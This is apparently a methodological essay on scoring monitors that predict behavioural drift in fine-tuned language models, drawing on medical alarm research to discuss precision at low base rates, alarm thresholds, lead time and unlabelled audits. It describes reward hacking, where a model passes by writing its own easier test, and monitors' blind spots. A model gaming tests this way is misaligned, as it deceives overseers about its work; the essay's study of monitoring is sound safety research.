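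Low base rates also reduce precision in hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model had its highest AUROC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but its precision there was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was 0.85 and the precision was 26%. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the MetroHealth encounters and 6.4% of the Oregon ones. With Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's error rates would have given a precision of about 50%.

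AUROC also doesn't measure how well a fixed alarm threshold works. When Nghiem and colleagues had a language model reword the instructions used to derive their trait directions, the AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the miss rate at the same threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

A precision-recall curve shows some of what AUROC leaves out. It plots precision against recall, the share of drift events caught, at every threshold. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends it when one class is much rarer. In one of the paper's simulations, a classifier caught 500 of 1,000 positive cases with 160 false alarms among 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve meant 1,600 false alarms, and precision fell from 76% to 24%.

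They also compared five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small regulatory molecules. On one test set, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. Random guessing would have had an AUPRC of about 0.008.

Many researchers have concluded that AUPRC is simply the better score when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing to support it. Their own argument starts from a pair of formulas. Let f(t) be the false-alarm rate at threshold t, let a(t) be the share of all cases that score above t, and take averages over the scores of the drifting cases:

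AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [f(t) / a(t)]

Dividing by a(t) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where few cases raise an alarm. Suppose a predictor scores four runs which, from highest score to lowest, are quiet, drifting, quiet and drifting. Its AUROC is 0.25, and swapping either the top two runs or the bottom two raises this to 0.50. Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.50 to 0.75 with the top swap but only to 0.58 with the bottom one.

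Which of these corrections matters more depends on the predictor's use, not on how rare drift is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are very harmful or the use is unknown, and AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses. They also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements within groups where positives are common. A developer who chose a drift predictor by AUPRC might therefore get one that works well on harmful-advice datasets, where drift is frequent, but poorly on ordinary data.

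Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also reject the claim that AUROC is misleading for rare events. But they add that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful, because it doesn't reflect the consequences of mistakes. They advise against AUPRC because it ignores correctly identified negatives and mixes ranking ability with usefulness.

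The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A precision-recall curve helps in choosing a threshold, and the objections are mainly to using the area under it to choose between models. Drift predictors pose a further difficulty because the curve depends on the base rate of the test set. A curve drawn from the trait-space test, where 46% of checkpoints were dangerous, would make the predictor look better than it would be in practice, just as the 98% precision does. Developers should recalculate the precision at each threshold for the base rate they expect in use.

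### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let p be the probability of drift once an alarm has sounded, C the cost of responding when there is no drift, and L the loss from failing to respond when there is. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of pL. It is better to respond when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The decision to respond depends only on the ratio of L to C. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond when the probability of drift exceeds 20%. Equivalently, the developer should respond when L/C is greater than the number of false alarms per true alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the trait-space monitor raises about 20 false alarms per true one, so L/C would have to exceed about 20.

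Doctors often use the rule in reverse, inferring L/C from the risk at which a patient would accept treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often operate more extensively when that risk is at least 10%, which implies that they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needs. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which imply values of L/C from 19 down to 1.5. Developers would probably disagree at least as widely about drift, where the harm from a miss is much less familiar.

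Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned this rule into a score for comparing predictors, called net benefit. If a test of n cases produces TP true alarms and FP false ones, and p_t is the probability at which one would act, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Because p_t equals C/(C + L), the last fraction equals C/L, so each true alarm counts as 1 and each false alarm subtracts C/L. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) compare a model with two policies, treating everyone and treating no one, across a range of thresholds. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. In their example of 740 men with suspected prostate cancer, using a model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than biopsying no one up to a threshold of about 90%.

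Suppose that an alarm from the trait-space monitor triggers a quick re-evaluation of the checkpoint, and that missing a dangerous checkpoint is 1,000 times as bad as re-evaluating a safe one. If 100 of 100,000 checkpoints are dangerous, the monitor's net benefit, multiplied by 100,000 for readability, is 98 − 1,990/1,000, or about 96. Re-evaluating every checkpoint would score 100 − 99,900/1,000, or 0.1. The monitor is therefore well worth using even though 95% of its alarms are false. Re-evaluating every checkpoint would be better only if a miss were more than about 53,000 times as bad as an unnecessary re-evaluation.

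The result can be very different if an alarm halts the training run. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs would drift, the monitor raises an alarm in all ten, and missing a drift does four times as much harm as stopping a run that wouldn't drift. If each caught drift counts as 1, each false alarm subtracts 1/4. With false alarms in 2% of the other 990 runs, the net benefit is 10 − 20/4, or 5. With false alarms in 22% of them, it is 10 − 218/4, or about −44, which is much worse than having no monitor. The monitor breaks even at a false alarm rate of about 4%.

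The published test had no false alarms in 12 quiet runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere up to about 22%. It therefore can't show whether halting runs on this monitor's alarms would help or do harm. Showing that the rate is below 4% would take about 73 independent quiet runs without a false alarm.

The loss L should include only harm that the response would prevent. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, a more effective treatment justifies a lower threshold. If restarting a run prevented drift only half the time, L would fall from 4C to 2C, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%.

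A very large L causes a different problem. If a missed drift event were 1,000 times as bad as a wasted run, the threshold would be about 0.1%. Suppose that 10% of runs drift, and that the monitor misses 1.8% of those and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet runs. A run without an alarm would have about a 0.2% chance of drifting, which is above the threshold, so the developer would have to stop every run under the rule. A more precise alarm would not help. The developer would need either a less disruptive response than stopping the run or a monitor that misses fewer drifting runs.

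### Two-stage alarms and alarm budgets

A less disruptive response to an alarm is to investigate before stopping anything. Nghiem and colleagues intend an alarm from their monitor to prompt a behavioural evaluation of the checkpoint. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would evaluate about 2,090 of every 100,000 checkpoints. Suppose the evaluation identifies 90% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly fails 1% of safe ones. It would flag about 88 dangerous checkpoints and 20 safe ones, raising the precision from 5% to 82%. However, the combined system would miss 12% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 2%, because a dangerous checkpoint now has to be caught at both stages.

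This calculation assumes that the safe checkpoints the monitor flags are no harder to evaluate than other safe checkpoints. They may well be harder, since many could lie just below the danger threshold. A checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 4% would exceed 6% on a repeat of the 72-question test about 16% of the time. If all the false alarms were like this, the evaluation would confirm about 320 of them, and precision would be about 22%. The second stage therefore needs many more questions than the original test, and preferably different ones.

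Wong and colleagues suggest bedside checks by nurses as a second stage for sepsis alerts. In their data, staff would have had to assess between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who developed it at any point in the hospital stay. A second stage that puts patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay would therefore waste much less effort than one that looks for sepsis within 12 hours.

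A team with limited time may instead set an alarm budget and investigate a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases. If staff can investigate 500 of 100,000 checkpoints and only 100 are dangerous, precision cannot exceed 20%, even with perfect ranking. The budget also makes the top of the ranking more important than the rest. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, but one was much better at placing positive cases near the top. If these were drift predictors, that one would find more drift within the budget, despite the equal AUROC.

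A budget keeps the workload steady but doesn't adjust to changes in risk. If a faulty dataset entered dozens of runs at once, a team that investigated only its usual number of cases would leave many dangerous checkpoints unexamined. In a quiet month, the same team would spend its time on checkpoints that are almost certainly safe. A developer can reduce this problem by also setting a probability threshold and bringing in more staff when more checkpoints exceed it than the budget covers.

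### Alarm fatigue

People may stop responding to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Dangerous cases can then go unaddressed even when the predictor flags them. If staff ignored a random half of the trait-space monitor's alarms, the share of dangerous checkpoints that went unaddressed would rise from 1.8% to 51%.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk of adopting an alarm before checking how well it works locally. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63, much lower than its developer had reported. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on admitted patients had found that the model caught 33% of cases with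 a precision of 12%. With a base rate of about 7%, an alert therefore gave staff little new information.

Too many alerts can lead an institution to switch the system off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. This episode does not show how often staff overlook a true alert because of earlier false ones, which would be more useful to know when designing a drift alarm.

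One option is to mute further alerts for a while after each one. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues did the same, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which mutes the alerts closer to onset.

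Muting could do similar damage in a training run. The trait-space monitor's five false alarms all came from runs that later drifted, so muting after each one might have hidden the correct alarm. A safer approach would be to group repeated alarms from one run into a single open case and alert staff again if the score rises further.

### When the base rate is unknown

Nobody has a reliable base rate for natural drift. The shares in published tests are no substitute, because they depend on which datasets the researchers chose. The best course is to report precision over a range of plausible base rates, along with the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. For the trait-space monitor, with its miss rate held at 1.8%, the results are:

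| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Precision if false-alarm rate is 0.4% | Precision if it is 2.0% | Precision if it is 4.4% | False alarms per true alarm at 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 85% | 71% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 71% | 33% | 18% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 203 |

A developer's own records can narrow the range. If careful testing of 200 independent past runs found no drift events, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that drift is about 1.5%. This bound applies only to similar future runs, so a developer should use separate ranges for different kinds of run, for example fine-tuning on vetted mathematics problems and fine-tuning on data that customers upload. Such records rarely provide a useful lower bound, because a developer would also expect to find no drift if drift were extremely rare.

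A developer often needs to know only whether the base rate is above or below a threshold. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm from the trait-space monitor justifies a response only when at least 1 checkpoint in about 500 is dangerous. A developer who is confident that drift is more common than that can act on the alarm without a more exact estimate. If the plausible range includes 1 in 500, the developer can look for a response that does less harm when the alarm is false, which would be justified at a lower base rate.

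## Measuring how early a warning comes

A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late for the developer to act on it. Lead time is the time of the drift event minus the time of the first alarm, so it is negative when the alarm comes late. Training steps are the natural unit for a training run, but days or releases make more sense for a change in a released product, such as a chatbot's growing use of goblin metaphors.

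A developer has to choose two other periods before scoring a predictor. The prediction horizon is how soon drift must follow an alarm for the alarm to count as correct. With a horizon of 50 steps, an alarm is correct only if drift follows within 50 steps. The minimum lead is the shortest warning that leaves time to act. If evaluating a suspect checkpoint takes as long as 15 steps of training, and training continues in the meantime, an alarm 10 steps before drift is no more useful than one that arrives at the same time as the drift.

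How early a warning must come depends on what the developer can undo. During training, the developer can usually return to an earlier checkpoint, so an alarm that comes at the same time as the drift event loses them only a few training steps. If a model keeps learning after release, users may already have relied on the drifted model's answers by the time the developer restores an earlier version.

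### The trait-space monitor's timing

Nghiem and colleagues measured lead time in the 24 test runs that crossed their 6% threshold for misaligned answers. They saved checkpoints every ten steps and compared the first checkpoint at which the measured rate exceeded 6% with the first at which the monitor's estimate did. The monitor's estimate crossed the threshold earlier in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero.

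The monitor seems to be consistently early for one combination of model and data and consistently late for another, which the mean does not show. The published error counts imply that the alarm was 10 steps early in all three Llama runs on risky financial advice, and 20 steps early in one Qwen run on the same data. It was 10 steps late in all three Gemma runs on subtly wrong advice, and in another of the Qwen runs. A developer with a new combination would not know whether to expect an early or a late alarm.

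Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a way to screen checkpoints with few resources and doesn't reliably give advance warning. Screening is still useful because the monitor doesn't require generating or grading any answers.

Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, leaves even less time for a warning. Drift along the trait directions built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but had levelled off by step 10 with full fine-tuning, so a monitor that runs every ten steps could not have followed the change as it happened.

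### How a lead-time figure can mislead

Widely spaced checkpoints make the timing imprecise. If the measured rate first exceeds 6% at step 50, and the previous checkpoint was at step 40, the model could have crossed the threshold at any point between them. The same is true of the monitor's estimate, so a recorded lead of zero could be a true lead or lag of almost 10 steps. Noise in the behavioural test can also make an alarm look early, because the test may have missed drift that had already happened. That could easily explain an early alarm in one run, but it is less likely to explain the same lead in all three Llama runs. A developer can reduce both problems by saving more checkpoints around the crossing and testing them with more questions.

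Average lead times usually leave out missed events, because a missed event has no alarm to time. Suppose one predictor catches 2 of 10 drift events, each 100 steps early. Another catches the same two just as early, and the other eight 20 steps early. The mean lead is 100 steps for the first predictor and 36 for the second, even though the second does at least as well on every event. The trait-space figures avoid this bias because the monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 24 runs. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) averages lead time only over the simulated networks that gave a valid alarm before they collapsed. It also reports the share of networks that did so, which readers need to interpret the lead times.

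Some runs end before any drift event. If an alarm comes at step 110 of a 120-step run and no drift is seen by the end, nobody knows whether drift would have followed at step 130. Statisticians call such a case censored. One fair approach is to score only checkpoints followed by at least a full prediction horizon of training. This doesn't help if the developer stopped the run because of the alarm.

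A published lead time may also rely on information that a live monitor would not have. In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) looks for warning signs before online discussions derail, using a measure of how differently two people feel about the words they share. The measure pools everything each person writes in the conversation, including later turns. Litchiowong acknowledges that the resulting lead times show how early a sign becomes visible in hindsight. A drift study would have the same problem if it used a whole run to decide which layer to monitor in that run.

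The most serious problem is that a false alarm can be mistaken for an early warning. The trait-space monitor raised five false alarms, one in each of the three Llama runs and two in a row in the Qwen run. All four runs later drifted, so the same alarms also gave the monitor its four early warnings. Whether they count as errors or successes depends on the horizon.

| When the monitor should raise an alarm | False alarms | Misses |
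|---|---|---|
| The rate is above 6% now | 5 of 251 (2.0%) | 4 of 217 (1.8%) |
| The rate is above 6% now or first crosses it within 10 steps | 1 of 227 (0.4%) | 24 of 241 (10.0%) |

The ten-step horizon turns four of the five false alarms into correct warnings. But the monitor should then also have raised an alarm at the last checkpoint before each crossing. There are 24 such checkpoints, assuming that no run had already crossed at its first checkpoint, and the monitor raised an alarm at only four of them, so its miss rate as a forecast of drift in the next ten steps is 83%. A 20-step horizon would remove the last false alarm and add more misses.

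The five alarms were probably not random errors, since they all came within 20 steps of a crossing. Even so, a developer should fix both the horizon and the event threshold in advance. If the horizon is as long as the run, even a random alarm counts as early whenever drift follows.

### Reporting lead time with false alarms

A lead time is meaningless without the false-alarm rate at the same alarm threshold, because a predictor that raises an alarm at the first checkpoint of every run has the longest possible lead time. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, such a predictor's mean lead would have been up to about 40 steps, nearly a hundred times the monitor's, but it would also have raised a false alarm in all 12 quiet runs.

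Evaluations should report the false-alarm rate as an absolute figure. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju proposes detecting drift from changes in distances between a model's internal representations. The method reportedly gives an earlier warning in 73% of models and has a false-alarm rate six times lower than that of Procrustes, another way of comparing representations. That ratio could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 6% to 1%, and a developer would face ten times as many false alarms in the first case as in the second.

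One good format is to set a fixed limit on false alarms and report the share of events that the predictor catches with at least the minimum lead time. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a benchmark for driver-assistance systems. The benchmark uses 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people whose cars could steer or control their speed automatically. One task is to predict from five seconds of data whether the driver will take back control within the next three seconds.

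In the detection version of the task, the model receives data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. In the anticipation version it doesn't, and for every real takeover the data must end at least one second before the driver begins to act, so any correct warning comes at least that early. The best detection model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.514, compared with 0.120 for guessing. The best anticipation model scored 0.070, compared with 0.035 for guessing, and giving models up to a minute of data didn't help. Nearly all the skill in the detection version therefore came from data showing a takeover that had already begun.

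The trait-space monitor's error rates may overstate its performance in a similar way. Of the 217 dangerous checkpoints in its test, 193 came after the first dangerous one in the same run, so its low miss rate mostly reflects how well it recognized drift that had already happened.

Wang and colleagues also set the alarm threshold to allow one false alarm per hour of driving. At that rate, the best detection model caught 28% of takeovers, while anticipation models caught at most 2%. The detection model's median earliest warning was 3.0 seconds, the longest that a three-second horizon allows, but this median excludes the 72% of takeovers that the model missed.

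In this format, the trait-space monitor detected 4 of 24 drift events (17%) at least 10 steps ahead and 1 of 24 (4%) at least 20 steps ahead, with no false alarms in the 12 quiet runs. These figures describe its value as an early warning much better than the mean lead of +0.4 steps.

### Detection delay and time to a false alarm

Change-point detection, a branch of statistics, deals with noticing when a stream of measurements has shifted. It scores a method by the expected delay between the change and the alarm, and by the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let x(t) be the measurement at checkpoint t, expressed in standard deviations above its normal average. CUSUM keeps a running total:

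S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the method raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. For independent, normally distributed measurements and k = 0.5, the standard results are:

| Limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Delay after a rise of 1 standard deviation | Delay after a rise of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 340 checkpoints | 8.4 checkpoints | 3.3 checkpoints |
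| 5 | about 930 checkpoints | 10.4 checkpoints | 4.0 checkpoints |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 cuts the rate of false alarms by almost two-thirds and delays detection of the smaller rise by only two more checkpoints. But even a delay of eight checkpoints would take up most of a 13-checkpoint run. Measurements from neighbouring checkpoints also tend to be similar, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than in the table.

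Delay is the time from when the measurements begin to shift until the detector raises an alarm, and lead time is the time from the alarm until the drift event. If activations begin to shift 12 checkpoints before behaviour crosses its threshold, a delay of 8 checkpoints leaves a lead time of 4. If they begin to shift only 5 checkpoints before, the same delay puts the alarm 3 checkpoints after the crossing. Measuring delay suits a model that keeps learning after release, because its training doesn't divide into separate runs. But it requires knowing when the change began, which researchers can often arrange for induced drift but rarely know for natural drift.

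### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Some researchers look for warning signs that don't depend on what causes the change. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves abruptly into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky with algae. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach one, an effect known as critical slowing down. In a simple model, a fraction a of each disturbance remains at the next step, and new noise with variance σ² is added:

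x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + noise

variance of x = σ² / (1 − a²)

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the share of a disturbance that remains after five steps from 3% to 59%, and increases the variance from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². Rising variance or growing similarity between successive measurements might therefore warn of a coming change of any kind.

These signs can fail even in simulations. Bandara and colleagues simulated four kinds of system, including epidemics and interacting species, on 40 networks and pushed each one to a tipping point. When they weakened the links between nodes to cause the tipping, the ordinary variance across nodes gave a clear signal in at most 20% of the networks. Weakening the links also shrank the differences between nodes that came from the network's structure, which hid the signal. Subtracting each node's own early value before calculating the variance solved most of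 the problem. The signal then steepened significantly in at least 85% of networks under eight of the ten conditions tested. The trait-space monitor similarly compares each model with its own starting point. Every system in the simulations tips, so the study can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for systems that stay stable.

Studies of real data can have the same gap. Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, searched for signs of slowing down in the records of 9,401 students who stopped using an online mathematics platform before finishing their practice. They found signs in 88.2% of these students but had no comparison group of students who carried on. Suppose 10% of all students drop out and the signs also appear in 80% of those who don't. A student with the signs would then have an 11% chance of dropping out, hardly more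 than the average student.

The timing of the warnings is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 78% came in the second half of a student's record, but about 69% would have come then if warnings had been spread evenly over the problems where the method could give one. It appears to need 50 problems before it can give a warning, and students solved an average of 178. There were also slightly fewer warnings in the last quarter than in the third, which doesn't suggest a steady build-up towards dropping out.

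Saqr and colleagues also discuss students who showed signs only in the first half and did not go on to drop out. They argue that many of these warnings were correct because the students' scores later changed substantially. Scores rose in 59% of these cases and fell in 41%, and only 29% of the changes were statistically significant. If a change in either direction can confirm a warning, few warnings will count as false.

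Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, identify a further bias in testing warning signs only on systems known to have collapsed. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they examined only the systems that had collapsed, the usual warning signs gave too many false positives. A system that collapses by chance has often just had several disturbances in the same direction, which can look like slower recovery and rising variance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing training runs before they know which will drift, then scoring the predictor on all of them.

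There is little evidence so far that these signs precede changes in language models. In a small exploratory study, Llama-3.1-70B held 26 long conversations in which it had to avoid contractions or resist a user's attempts to get unsafe answers. It broke its instructions in 21 conversations, nearly always abruptly, and its activations showed no spike in variance beforehand. The study recorded activations only every five turns, so it could have missed a brief spike. The signs may also be absent because critical slowing down appears only when conditions change slowly compared with the system's own pace. Fine-tuning may be too fast for that, especially when it changes all of a model's parameters.

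### Forecasting the onset before training begins

A forecast made before training gives the longest lead time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast when a model will start to cheat during reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns a high score. This cheating is called reward hacking. Their main experiment used 992 programming problems with a loophole that let the model pass by writing its own, easier test. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. This is a high threshold for a drift event, and a developer would want to stop training well before reaching it.

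A model's initial rate of hacking is not enough to predict the onset. One model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the threshold. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing, and repeated runs with the same settings had different onsets. SimHack therefore forecasts a range of onset times for each combination of starting model and training settings.

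SimHack does not simulate the network itself. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of answers, B, from these probabilities for the problems in use, and then updates the probabilities, S, for all problems. In simplified form, the update is

S(t + 1) ∝ α(B) × S(t) + β(B)

The α term strengthens or weakens behaviour the model already shows. The β term adds new tendencies, including hacking that spreads from one problem to others. The researchers estimate both terms from real training runs, then simulate a new training recipe many times to get a range of onsets.

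In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to forecast the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight recipes. The larger model was also trained ten times with each recipe. The baseline used five of those ten runs to predict the other five, with results averaged over 100 random splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
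| Loss for the 20th-percentile onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much by chance that five runs give only a rough estimate of the median, whereas SimHack uses data from ten runs to simulate 100. The five-run baseline takes a lot of compute but is not very accurate. A baseline that needs less compute would have been more informative, such as assuming that the larger model starts hacking at the same step as the smaller one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the simulation adds.

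The 20th percentile is the step by which one run in five has reached onset, so it matters more than the median to a developer who wants to stop in time. The loss penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. On this measure, SimHack was barely better than the five real runs overall and worse for three of the eight recipes.

Censoring also affects the results, because Deng and colleagues record a run's last step as the onset when the run never reaches it. For one recipe, with a lower learning rate, SimHack and the baseline both had zero error, probably because hacking never became dominant in either the real or the simulated runs. Correctly forecasting that hacking will not take over is useful, but it doesn't show how well a method predicts when hacking will take over. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and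 26.9% for the baseline. The rank correlation is also imprecise because there are only eight recipes, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model, which take about 49 each. But SimHack also needs the larger model's starting probabilities. The researchers estimated these from 1,024 answers to each problem, or about a million in total. That is roughly twenty times as many answers as a run of average length generates at the default settings. A developer can reuse these estimates for every recipe that starts from the same model, so the method is most worthwhile for comparing many recipes.

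Deng and colleagues designed several problem orders to delay hacking and chose the four that did best in simulation. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orders. They did not train models on the rejected designs, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from selecting with SimHack and how much from the designs themselves.

SimHack also needs earlier runs that used the same set of problems and showed the same kind of hacking. It can forecast when a known failure will become common under new training settings, but it cannot forecast a failure absent from those runs.

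## Scoring when nobody has labelled the cases

Every score so far needs a label for each case. Nghiem and colleagues could count the monitor's misses because they had asked every checkpoint in their test 72 questions. A developer's own records rarely come with such labels, usually because nobody has paid for the reviews. Statisticians have good methods for that problem, most of them from medicine. But some labels concern what a model believes or intends, and it is not clear that any review could supply them.

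### Auditing the quiet cases

Reviewing only the alarms takes the least staff time. This measures precision but can't reveal misses, because nobody reviews the checkpoints that raised no alarm. Suppose a predictor scores 10,000 checkpoints, which we can treat as independent, and flags 200 of them. Staff review all 200 and find real drift in 20. Precision is 10%, but any drifting checkpoints among the other 9,800 go uncounted.

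To estimate how many drifting checkpoints the predictor missed, staff also need to review a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they check 500 of the 9,800 and find drift in one, that rate implies about 19.6 drifting checkpoints among the 9,800. The predictor's recall is then 20/(20 + 19.6), or about 50%.

After scaling up the unflagged sample, recall is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 1.8%. If the 700 reviewed checkpoints were pooled without scaling, recall would appear to be 95% (20 of 21 drifting checkpoints) and the false-alarm rate 27% (180 of 679 quiet ones). Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which doctors biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but few with a normal one. The scan seems to detect 91% of cancers,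 but only 57% after a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, which scales up the sample in the same way.

The correction removes the bias but can leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact 95% interval for one case in 500 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or from less than one missed checkpoint to about 109. Recall could therefore be anywhere from roughly 16% to 98%, though the one confirmed miss lowers the top of that range to 20 in 21, or about 95%. Estimated recall would have been 100% if the audit had found no drift, and 34% if it had found two cases.

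Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% had their diagnosis checked, mostly those with high test scores. The test's true AUROC was 0.75, but estimates corrected for the unchecked cases ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 across five repetitions. The study was about as precise as one with 100 patients who had all been checked, and its 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

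A larger audit narrows the interval on recall, but slowly. If staff reviewed 2,000 unflagged checkpoints and found four drifting, estimated recall would still be about 50%, with an interval of 29% to 79%. They could concentrate on checkpoints that scored just below the alarm threshold, where misses are probably most common, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would still need to review enough of the rest, because if 9,000 checkpoints have low scores and staff find no drift in a sample of 100, the 95% upper bound is still about 266 missed cases.

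The correction also assumes that only the predictor's score affects which checkpoints staff review. If staff also investigate unflagged checkpoints after user complaints, the reviewed sample will contain too much drift and the predictor will look worse than it is. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that precision can be biased too when other information influences which cases get checked. Developers should still investigate complaints but keep those cases out of the random audit.

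### Correcting a judge's mistakes

Since human review is expensive, a developer may have a language model judge all 10,000 checkpoints. When drift is rare, even a good judge can produce more false positives than real ones. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, give the standard correction. Let p be the share of cases that the judge labels positive, q₁ its sensitivity (the share of real cases it recognizes) and q₀ its specificity (the share of other cases it clears). If the true rate is π, then

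p = q₁π + (1 − q₀)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic error rates from a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). If a judge of misaligned answers had the same error rates and labelled 6% of a model's answers misaligned, the corrected rate would be 3.3%. That would move a checkpoint at Nghiem and colleagues' threshold well into the safe range. But three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, so the true rate of misaligned answers could be anything from zero to about 6%.

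The effect on a predictor's score can be much larger. Suppose that 20 of the 200 flagged checkpoints and 20 of the 9,800 unflagged ones are drifting, so true recall is 50%. A judge with GPT-5.4's error rates would label about 23 flagged checkpoints and 330 unflagged ones as drifting. Scored against those labels, the predictor would appear to have caught only 7% of the drift. More generally, treating one fallible method as error-free biases the estimated error rates of the others, as Walter and Irwig describe.

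The developer can recover the 50% by applying the correction separately to flagged and unflagged checkpoints, but only with an extremely precise estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. The true rate in this example is 3.2%. An estimate of 3.0% would give a corrected recall of about 33%, and an estimate of 3.4% would give a negative number of missed checkpoints. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of human-labelled examples to narrow the final interval. When drift is rare, most of those examples should be quiet cases, because the judge's false positives cause most of the uncertainty.

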